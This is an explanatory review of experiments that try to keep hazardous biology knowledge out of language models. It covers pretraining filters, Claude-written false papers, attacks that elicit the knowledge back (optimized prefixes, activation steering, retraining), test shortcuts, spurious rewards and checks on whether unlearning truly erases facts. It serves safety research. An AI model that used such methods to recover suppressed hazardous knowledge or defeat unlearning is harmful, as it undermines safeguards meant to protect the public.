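The strongly filtered model scored at chance (25%) on the cloze test, so false documents could hardly lower its score. The score could fall well below 25% only if the false answers matched wrong options on the test. Claude had no direct way to match them because the rewriting prompts contained no test questions.

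The same model scored about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice test, which is too much to be luck. It may have learned some of the answers from relevant documents that the filter missed, about 2% of them in the researchers' own check, or it may have been good at ruling out options. In either case, false documents could have lowered this score.

Annealing, which included example questions and answers, also raised the multiple-choice scores by 4.7 points without the filter and 2.1 points with the strong filter, while the cloze scores either fell or hardly changed. So a gain of about two points in only the multiple-choice scores can occur without any documents, true or false, about the tested facts.

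### What the false documents did

O'Brien and colleagues compared the models under five conditions, using both versions of the test each time. They tested them:

- with no attack
- with 16 example questions and answers in the prompt
- with a string of text before each question, optimized to draw out correct answers
- with changes to the model's internal activity, optimized for the same purpose
- after further training on the original, true papers.

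The false documents helped on one of these ten measures. Models that had trained on them seemed slightly slower to improve on the multiple-choice test when the researchers later trained them on the true papers, as one would expect if false answers were competing with true ones. But the false documents did not slow improvement on the cloze test, so this is weak evidence that the models had acquired false beliefs.

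The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that adding false documents was better than filtering alone. On the other measures, scores were more likely to rise than to fall. The researchers show the sizes of these changes in a chart and describe only their direction in the text. They write in the main text that training on the false documents would "often" increase the filtered models' knowledge, and in the chart's caption that it "sometimes" weakened resistance to attacks. "Knowledge" here means the test score, since the researchers suggest that the models were exploiting the test.

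A model cannot raise its cloze scores by comparing options, so it matters whether those scores rose too. Excluding the one measure on which the false documents helped, four of the remaining nine use multiple-choice questions and five use cloze. The researchers' wording suggests that more than half of the nine rose, which would have to include at least one cloze score. If so, comparing options cannot explain the whole pattern. But the filtered model started at chance on the unattacked cloze test, so a small rise there could easily be luck.

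Small changes on the multiple-choice test are also hard to interpret. A model that can answer 35% of such questions would score between about 32% and 38% on most sets of 868. The researchers report two scores for the strongly filtered model on the same questions, 35.37% in one table and 34.68% in another, a difference of six questions.

They also released only one model for each version of the false documents. Models trained the same way can differ by chance, for example because they read the documents in a different order, and one model per version isn't enough to measure that variation. They were presumably limited by cost, since the computing contract for the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

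Rises on several measures are better evidence than a rise on one, but these measures are not independent because they use the same models and many of the same questions. A model that happened to do well on one would probably do well on others. The experiment is convincing evidence that these documents did not suppress the models' scores, but weaker evidence that false documents in general raise them.

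### A second attempt, with false answers to harmful requests

O'Brien and colleagues also tried false text in a smaller experiment on whether models comply with harmful requests. They used two 1.7-billion-weight models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and the other on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. Claude rewrote harmful answers so that they still complied with the request but gave wrong information, and the researchers trained both models on the results.

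OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the models' responses to 250 new requests for both attempted and successful compliance. With no attack, the grade rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for the ordinary model and from 0.00 to 0.27 for the filtered one. With example answers in the prompt, it fell from 0.67 to 0.29 for the ordinary model but only from 0.85 to 0.83 for the filtered one. The researchers concluded that the method was largely ineffective.

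Here too, training on deliberately wrong material raised some of the scores it was supposed to lower. The likely reason is that the false answers were examples of complying with harmful requests, so the models learned to comply more often, and the grader gave credit for trying. Their scores could have risen this way without the models learning any correct information. This explanation does not carry over directly to the biology result, because WMDP-Bio tests specific facts rather than a habit of complying.

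### What the researchers think happened

O'Brien and colleagues offer two conjectures about the biology experiment and test neither. One, which would explain the rise in scores, is that the "biology-flavored" documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the test. The strong filter had removed many documents containing specialist terms, and both rewrites would have restored some of those terms or the subjects they belong to, which may have helped the models rule out options.

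The other conjecture is that Claude rewrote the papers one at a time, with no overall plan, so they did not form a coherent set of false beliefs. For example, the frog's vagus nerve might release melatonin in one paper and insulin in another. This would explain why the scores did not fall, but not why they rose. The conjecture fits Krestnikov's results on random and consistent errors, although he also trained his models on correct solutions.

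The models in the table above allow an indirect check of the familiarity conjecture. The weak filter replaced some of the removed annealing documents with flagged documents that the classifier had judged harmless, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly unchanged. The weakly filtered model was therefore trained on more true text containing specialist terms than the strongly filtered one. It scored 1.4 points lower on the multiple-choice test and 2.3 points higher on the cloze test, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

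If exposure to the vocabulary were enough to raise scores substantially, we would expect a clearer advantage. But the harmless documents may have been less related to the test's subjects than the rewritten papers were, so this is only slight evidence against the conjecture.

Practice with the test format is a less likely explanation. The false documents were rewritten papers, not sets of questions. When the researchers separately trained two of their models on multiple-choice questions, their scores rose by only about two points.

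### What the design leaves open

The experiment's design does not rule out that the models learned some true facts. The researchers do not offer this as an explanation, so what follows is inference from their methods.

The plausible documents are the more obvious source, because Claude was instructed to keep common knowledge in them. Most of the test questions are expert-level, so these true sentences would seldom answer one outright, but they could help a model eliminate options. Claude may also have left some advanced statements unchanged, since the papers average about 6,000 tokens. The rewritten papers included sources of the test questions, so even a little surviving text could contain answers. The researchers do not report checking how much remained.

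The scrambled documents are less likely to have preserved what the original papers said, but they may have introduced true statements about cells. For example, the model might have learned from them that ribosomes make proteins and used this to reject a wrong answer. There may not have been many such statements, judging by the sample passage in the prompt, which mostly strings the terms together at random. If the scrambled documents raised scores as much as the plausible ones did, leakage from the original papers would be a less likely explanation for both increases.

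Two further experiments could separate these possibilities. The first would train a strongly filtered model on the same amount of true biology from unrelated fields, perhaps using the 66,360 general biology papers that the benchmark's makers supply. If its scores rose as much, familiarity would probably be enough to explain the result. The second would remove every surviving true statement from the plausible documents and check whether scores still rose.

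It would also help to compare each WMDP-Bio question with the rewritten version of the paper it came from, but the source of each question was not published. O'Brien and colleagues had created another test that would avoid this problem, with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of individual papers in the same collection. For each question, one could check whether the rewritten paper still contained the correct answer, omitted it or replaced it with one of the wrong options. The researchers used this test elsewhere in the project but report no results on it for the models trained on false documents.

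Both models are public, so other researchers could run these checks without repeating the pretraining. EleutherAI's model card lists the two models but leaves them out of its table of scores, and no one appears to have published an independent study of them.

Adding something to filtering has had more success elsewhere. *DETER* (2026) reports that, in language models with up to one billion weights trained from scratch, suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining in addition to filtering made that knowledge substantially harder to train back in than filtering alone did. That experiment used a different subject and smaller models, so it is not a replication of the one with false biology documents. But it suggests that filtering can be improved on, even though these two sets of documents did not do so.

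## Test scores that rise without new knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents helped their models exploit the biology test, WMDP-Bio, without teaching them any biology. A model can raise its score in this way by finding shortcuts, getting used to the test's format or becoming familiar with the field's vocabulary. Results from models never trained on the false documents give some idea of how much each of these could add to the score.

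### Guessing from the options

Picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio but uses only one kind of clue. To test how well models could score using every kind of clue in the options, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four options for each question without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023 and the benchmark came out in March 2024.

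All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If each had guessed independently at its own success rate, they would all have been right on only about 179. So the models were largely responding to the same features of the options. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut questions and the other 868 as robust, and reported accuracy on each group:

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Share of correct answers that came from shortcut questions |
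|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 44% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 40% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 44% |

The last column follows from the others. The unfiltered model answered 297 shortcut questions and 375 robust ones correctly, so just under a third of the test supplied 44% of its correct answers. Leaving the shortcut questions out lowers its score by 9.6 points. (The strong filter's row does not quite add up. Its two subset scores imply 39.3% overall, not 39.91%, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

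Guessing from the options seems to take some knowledge of biology. The strong filter, which removed biology documents from the training data, lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by only 9 on the robust ones. If guessing relied only on superficial clues such as length, the filter should have made little difference to the shortcut questions. The drop may be larger on those questions partly because they also cover better-known facts, which the unfiltered model had learned.

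The two filtered models allow a cleaner comparison. The weakly filtered model had read more harmless scientific text containing specialist terms. It got 31 more of the shortcut questions right than the strongly filtered model, a lead of 7.7 points, but had no such lead on the robust questions. This would be expected if knowing the vocabulary helps a model exploit the answer options, although a gap this size between two single models could be partly luck.

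Models could still guess some answers correctly after the 405 questions were removed. Llama 3.3 got 291 of the 868 robust questions right (33.5%) without seeing the questions, a count found by subtracting the 405 from its total. The same subtraction gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. These figures are probably a little low, because the selection discarded lucky guesses that all three models shared and kept the unlucky ones.

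The strongly filtered model scored 34.68% on the same questions when shown the question text. Its ten points above chance may therefore reflect very little knowledge of the tested facts, if a model with 6.9 billion weights can exploit the answer options about as well as one ten times its size.

### What a model can work out without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options, without the questions, from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

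They tested for memorization and found little sign of it. In one check, they kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorized the right letter could do well. In two others, they left the options blank or omitted them. Across these checks, accuracy exceeded that of the simple strategy only once, and barely.

They then separated clues within a single option from clues that depend on comparing options. An option containing the word "always" might look wrong by itself, whereas an even number stands out only if the other three are odd. The models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option alone than when they saw all four together, so comparing options helped. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged each option alone.

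A model may also reconstruct the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original. This strategy requires some knowledge of the subject. For example, a model must have learned what atria and ventricles are to infer that options listing different combinations of them belong to a question about animal hearts.

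False biology papers are unlikely to teach a model to prefer long answer options, because they contain no answer options. They could make the model more familiar with the subject, which would help it guess the question from the options and eliminate wrong answers. Shortcuts are therefore a plausible explanation for higher multiple-choice scores, but mainly when combined with this familiarity.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that filtered models can learn test-taking tricks from very few questions. The researchers used 32 questions to optimize changes to the models' internal activity, then applied those changes on the rest of the test. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but cloze scores did not. Thirty-two questions cannot contain the answers to hundreds of others, and the researchers suspect that the models had learned general heuristics for multiple choice.

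The obvious control is to run the options-only test on a filtered model and on the same model with false documents added to its training data. If the false documents raise the options-only score by as much as the ordinary score, better guessing is enough to explain the gain. O'Brien and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Scoring rules could also help. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend methods from educational testing, such as deducting points for wrong answers and letting the test-taker abstain. On a four-option test, deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer brings a random guesser's expected score to zero. But a model that can rule out one wrong option and guesses among the rest still gains an average of a ninth of a point per question, so this penalty does not remove the benefit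 of partial elimination. They also list a method that would measure elimination directly, in which the test-taker crosses out wrong options until unsure.

### Practice with the format

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much practice with a test's format can add to a model's score. They call training on material that resembles the test "training on the test task", and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They distinguish it from training on the test's own questions, which is a recognised form of cheating.

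They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, none of them fine-tuned for conversation, and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the chance level, *C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and *c* is the point on the logarithmic scale at which models begin to beat chance. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

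The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Many older models that had scored at chance made double-digit gains, while newer ones improved comparatively little. The gap between the groups became small and statistically insignificant, so most of the newer models' advantage had apparently come from earlier exposure to similar tasks.

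Two further experiments support this reading. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of only the older models on the practice material, the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. On ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score in cloze form, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Memorized answers should have helped in either form, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice itself.

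One proposed reason is that a model may identify the right answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to connect it to the right letter. Balepur and colleagues discuss this weakness of the format in a 2025 critique. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model became competent at completing factual sentences after about 70,000 training steps, but at multiple-choice questions only after about 99,000. Practice during such an interval could raise a score by bringing out facts the model had already stored (elicitation).

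Scores on WMDP-Bio also suggest that models can differ in multiple-choice skill without differing on cloze tests. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 52.42% on the robust multiple-choice questions and the unfiltered model scored 43.20%, but they scored about the same on the cloze version, at 36.15% and 36.34%. If Gemma were better at comparing options, that would explain the pattern, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two versions use different sets of questions.

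O'Brien and colleagues recognised that their filtered models might be scoring too low because the test format was unfamiliar. They fine-tuned two models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. The unfiltered model's robust score rose from 43.55% to 45.62%, and the weakly filtered model's rose from 33.87% to 35.83%. The models gained 18 and 17 correct answers out of 868, so the gap between them barely changed.

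The gains were probably so small because both models had already been trained on plenty of practice material. Their annealing data included 8.43 billion tokens from Flan, a large collection of instructions and questions in many formats, more than 200 times the size of the additional practice set. They resembled the newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison, which had little left to gain from more practice.

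Format familiarity is therefore a poor explanation for a rise after training on false documents. If almost 100,000 actual questions added only two points, rewritten papers should have added less. The control did not include the strongly filtered model that was trained on the false documents, but that model's annealing data came from the same mixture, minus the roughly 9% of documents that the filter removed. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the models with and without false documents identical practice and testing them again. Any gain due to format familiarity should then disappear.

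### The right words in false sentences

Familiarity with a domain can raise the probability a model gives to a correct answer, even if that answer appears in none of its training documents. Suppose a test includes the question "Which vessel carries blood from a frog's heart to its lungs and skin?" The answer is the pulmocutaneous artery. Training data without amphibian anatomy may not contain the word "pulmocutaneous", so a model trained on that data gives the answer a very low probability.

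Now suppose the model trains on many false documents with sentences such as "The pulmocutaneous artery returns blood from a frog's kidneys to its heart." This sentence gets the direction and the organ wrong, and it doesn't mention the lungs or skin. But training on such sentences makes the model more likely to produce the artery's name in any passage about a frog's blood vessels, including the test question. It also teaches the model to finish the word "pulmocutaneous" after producing the first part.

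With invented but reasonable numbers, and each answer split into three tokens, the effect on the cloze score (the last column) might look like this:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Third token | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pulmocutaneous artery", before | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −3.70 |
| "pulmocutaneous artery", after | 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −1.95 |
| "hepatic portal vein", before and after | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −2.64 |

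Before training on false documents, the model scores a wrong answer, the hepatic portal vein, highest; afterwards, it scores the correct answer highest. More than half of the improvement comes from the second token, "cutaneous", because it follows "pulmo" in every document that uses the word "pulmocutaneous", regardless of the document's errors.

A cloze test does not remove the effect of familiarity, because familiarity changes an answer's score directly, without any comparison of options. Balepur and colleagues' 2024 experiments distinguished clues that depend on the group of options from clues within a single option, and cloze scoring removes only the first kind. The cloze version of WMDP-Bio also keeps many of the 405 shortcut questions. O'Brien and colleagues excluded only the 197 questions that do not make sense without the options, so at least 208 shortcut questions remain.

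There is some evidence that models learn in this way. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that language models are biased towards learning which words occur together rather than the facts that connect them. In its experiments, pretrained models fine-tuned on new facts stored the two kinds of learning in different layers. Resetting the upper layers removed the word associations and helped the models learn the facts.

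This is consistent with the limit on what uninformative documents can do, because the false sentence still links the name to frogs and their blood vessels. That link doesn't show what the artery does, but it may be enough for the model to pick the artery over three less suitable options.

Whether this helps across a whole test depends on the wrong options. Suppose a second question has the same options but asks which vessel carries blood from a frog's gut to its liver, so the correct answer is the hepatic portal vein. Before the false training, the model in the table would probably get this question right and the one about the lungs and skin wrong. If it answers "pulmocutaneous artery" to every question about frog vessels after the training, it will get the lungs and skin question right and this one wrong, leaving its total score unchanged.

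Familiarity raises the total score only if correct answers tend to fit the subject better than wrong ones do. It is reasonable to guess that they do in WMDP-Bio, since large models can answer half of its questions correctly from the options alone, but nobody appears to have measured how much of this comes from vocabulary. Such a difference can arise when the correct and wrong answers come from different sources. HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, had the highest options-only accuracy in the 2024 experiments, at 58.5%. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a separate biology test, they told it to keep the options similar in length and try not to make the correct one the longest.

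Pairs like the two frog questions, which researchers call contrast sets, are also the best control for this mechanism. The 2025 critique recommends them for detecting models that ignore part of the input. A model that has learned both facts gets both questions right. One that always picks the more familiar term gets exactly one right, and one that picks between the two vessels at random gets both right a quarter of the time. If false documents had raised WMDP-Bio scores through familiarity alone, the proportion of pairs with two correct answers should not have risen.

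Contrast sets also test whether a model relies on shortcuts in the options even when it can see the question. A high options-only score doesn't show this, because a model that can guess without the question may still use the question when it has one. The critique cites earlier work that used contrast sets on commonsense questions and found no model that ranked highly because of shortcuts in the options.

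Asking for a short written answer would be stricter than a cloze test. On a cloze test, the model only has to find "pulmocutaneous artery" more probable than three alternatives, but in a written answer the phrase has to be more probable than anything else the model might produce, including the names of a frog's other blood vessels. Balepur and colleagues recommend written answers more generally, partly because choosing an answer and producing one are different skills. Familiarity could still lead to a correct answer, since a model that had learned only one name for a frog's blood vessel might give it every time, but a contrasting question would expose that.

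Of the mechanisms considered here, domain familiarity is the best candidate for the biology result, because the false papers were full of biological language and familiarity can raise scores on both versions of the test. Comparing the two sets of rewritten papers would help test this explanation. Claude had to replace specialist names in the plausible set, which would often remove the correct term and might put a wrong option in its place, but it had to keep each paragraph's main subject in the scrambled set. If familiarity with particular terms raised the scores, the scrambled papers should have helped more on questions whose answers name those subjects, despite containing less true information about them.

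## Wrong training data that brings out knowledge the model already has

Training can bring out knowledge a model already has by changing habits such as giving vague answers or using a poor method when it has a better one. The training examples do not have to be correct to change these habits.

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that newts, like frogs, have three-chambered hearts. When asked about a newt, it writes something vague about amphibian circulation 70% of the time, "three" 20% of the time and "four" 10% of the time. Its developers then train it on short, definite statements about vertebrate anatomy, including the false one that a frog's heart has four chambers. That statement will probably make its answers about frogs worse, and some of the error may spread to newts. But if the vague answers fall to 10%, "three" rises to 55% and "four" rises to 35%, the model's accuracy on newts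 almost triples. This is consistent with the theorem on uninformative data, which limits accuracy to what the weights could already support.

If elicitation works this way, it should help most on questions that the false data do not contradict.

### Logic puzzles with wrong answers

Xie and Huang's group tested training on wrong answers to knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", Bob must be lying, because if he were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight and her claim that he is a knave would also be true. So Bob is a knave, and Ann is a knight because her statement is true.

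In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles and their answers, without any reasoning steps. They used up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people in a puzzle. To make a wrong answer for a puzzle with *N* people, they picked a random number from 1 to *N* and swapped the knight or knave label for that many people. On the test, an answer counted as correct only if it identified everyone correctly.

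Llama 3 8B got better at new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong. GPT-4o mini did not improve when trained on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, and it got worse at easier puzzles with two to four people. It improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama may have learned from the parts of each wrong answer that were right, which would be leakage. There is less truth in those answers than one might expect. If every number from 1 to *N* is equally likely, the average share of people identified correctly is

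(*N* − 1) / (2*N*)

That is 25% for two people and 40% for five, so each person's label is wrong more often than it is right. With five people, the exact opposite of the truth comes up 20% of the time, and no other answer comes up more than 4% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly and gave the most probable answer would get every puzzle wrong.

The wrong answers are more reliable about which people are of the same kind. Switching everyone's label leaves those relationships intact, and on average 60% of the pairs in a five-person puzzle keep the correct relationship. Llama could have learned the relationships from the wrong answers and used its existing knowledge that knights tell the truth to decide which group was the knights. This is speculative, but it would combine leakage with elicitation.

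Another result suggests that training on these puzzles can build a new ability. After Llama was fine-tuned on correct answers, a simple classifier could use its internal activity to tell with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement about a puzzle was true. The classifier did much worse before Llama was fine-tuned. Training on wrong answers may therefore have built some new ability too, rather than only eliciting knowledge the model already had.

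It also tests a skill, so a better method helps with puzzles the model has never seen. A better method could not supply a missing fact about frogs.

### Less accurate biographies, more accurate answers

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) is closer to the question about facts. It fine-tuned three models to write biographies, summaries of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model's own earlier answers, which contained many errors.

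They then filtered the claims in two ways. One filter kept claims that the relevant Wikipedia text supported. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The researchers treat the probe's predictions as a measure of what the model believes. To make the comparison fair, they kept the same number of claims in each version of a document and substituted a refusal when no claims survived.

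The test covered 932 people who did not appear in the training biographies. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own claims, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
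| Model's own claims, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own claims worked best when the researchers used the probe to filter them, even though this left more errors in the training text than filtering by Wikipedia did. Training on claims chosen at random also raised the score by 24 points. Before training, about 30% of Mistral's claims about the test subjects were supported. If Mistral was about as accurate on the people in the training set, most of the randomly chosen claims were unsupported too.

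The training could not have taught Mistral much about people the training text did not mention. Instead, it changed how much the model wrote. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per answer before training, and 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported claims after training on the probe-filtered text. So the model stated fewer true things but left out nearly all of its errors. This is an improvement if a test measures precision, but it might not be if the test requires a particular fact.

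Training on true text sometimes made the model less accurate about book and film plots. The share of Llama 2 7B's claims that were supported fell from 47.4% to 25.8% after training on Wikipedia's plot summaries, but rose to 59.2% when the model was instead trained on its own claims, filtered by the probe. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* cites earlier work on short questions that also found that correct but unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate. One plausible reason is that they train the model to produce claims that aren't based on what it learned earlier.

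This makes it harder to explain the biology result as elicitation. The less accurate data helped here because they matched what the model had already learned. Claude's false papers were full of material that the filtered model had rarely seen, so by this reasoning they should have made it less accurate.

### Rewarding wrong answers

The best-known case of improvement from wrong data comes from reinforcement learning. Instead of copying a text, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used a common algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The strength of the push towards or away from an answer is

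advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model is asked, "A frog's egg divides into two cells, and every cell then divides in each further round. How many cells are there after six rounds?" The correct answer is 64, but training rewards 32, the result of missing a round. If two of eight attempts give 32, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training therefore discourages 64, but it also encourages the nearly correct method in the two rewarded attempts, which is to keep doubling and finish with a number. If no attempt gave 32, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

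Shao and colleagues chose their wrong answers in much the same way. They had the model answer each training question many times, kept only the questions where its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that answer. They also tried other rewards. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

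| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain seems to have come from the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Rewarding wrong answers quickly raised the share of answers with code to about 90%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

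Shao and colleagues also got the model to use this method without any training, by making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, presumably because that model had not learned to reason well in code.

But code cannot be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, although it shrank on harder tests. They suggest two other reasons why wrong answers help. Many are close to the correct answer, as with the dividing egg, so much of the reasoning behind them is sound. The model also earns the reward only if the checking program can read its answer, which encourages it to finish its work properly.

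Random rewards need a different explanation, because they favour no answer over any other. Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far an update can change each token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.90, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, but the lower limit of 0.72 can be reached. Clipping therefore sometimes stops training from lowering the token's probability but never from raising it. As a result, random rewards make tokens the model already favoured slightly more likely on average. When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

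In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they put more weight on clipping and warned that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

### Doubts about the mathematics results

The gains depended heavily on the model. Wrong-answer rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but wrong-answer and random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining. The results roughly fit the idea that wrong rewards bring out abilities a model already has, since they would then help only models with suitable abilities. If wrong rewards taught mathematics, they would probably help more widely.

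But Qwen may have memorized the test itself. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

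If contamination explains the improvement, it is still elicitation, because the answers were already in the model's weights. But the wrong rewards would then have brought out memorised solutions to particular problems rather than a general ability to solve them.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes this view and tries to locate the switch to memorised answers in particular layers of the model. It assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were leaked. This assumption helps in choosing which questions to examine, but it means the analysis cannot be used to estimate what proportion of the gain came from memory.

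*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2025) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. It finds that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but that this alone does not improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Chen's group considers the bias from clipping too small to act as a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. The survey concludes that the mechanism is still an open question, partly because the competing experiments used different models, prompts and clipping.

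A simpler objection is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training. Starting scores do vary. Shao and colleagues give 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, while the same model starts at 4.82% in another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

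*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless filler text as the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training. The filler contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems, whether by reasoning or from memory. Training on wrong rewards may achieve much the same thing with more computation.

Wrong rewards can also harm a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The trained models also became less likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, as would be expected if training makes a model repeat its most common approach and try others less often. However, 16.4% of the supposedly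 wrong labels turned out to be correct.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the biology experiment, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so a wrong reward can only select among things the model already does. A false document can introduce claims and phrasing that the model would never have produced.

### Testing whether a fact is still in the weights

Separating elicitation from teaching requires training data that could not have supplied the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) used such data in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test whether unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, erases facts or only hides them.

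Their test has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on the correct answers to four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, the held-out facts.

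The retraining data contain no information about the held-out facts, so if accuracy on those facts rises well above what guessing and practice with the format can explain, the answers must already have been in the weights. The test can detect hidden facts because unlearning often makes a model answer badly across a whole subject, and retraining on some of the facts reverses this for the others.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The first trains the model to make true statements less probable. The second, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when the topic to be unlearned comes up. The third trains the model on false statements, with one sentence for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question, presenting that option as true. For a question about the number of chambers in a frog's heart, the model would be trained on one sentence each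 for two, four and five chambers.

They measured the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both models received the same retraining, which controls for format familiarity. The recovery rate was at least 88% on historical dates, general exam questions and a reduced version of the WMDP benchmarks for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Training on the wrong answers had also initially lowered accuracy less than the other two methods had.

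The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 27.8 points out of 35, or 79% of the original advantage over chance. Deeb and Roger also used the held-out questions to select the learning rate and stopping point, which inflates the scores slightly. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion.

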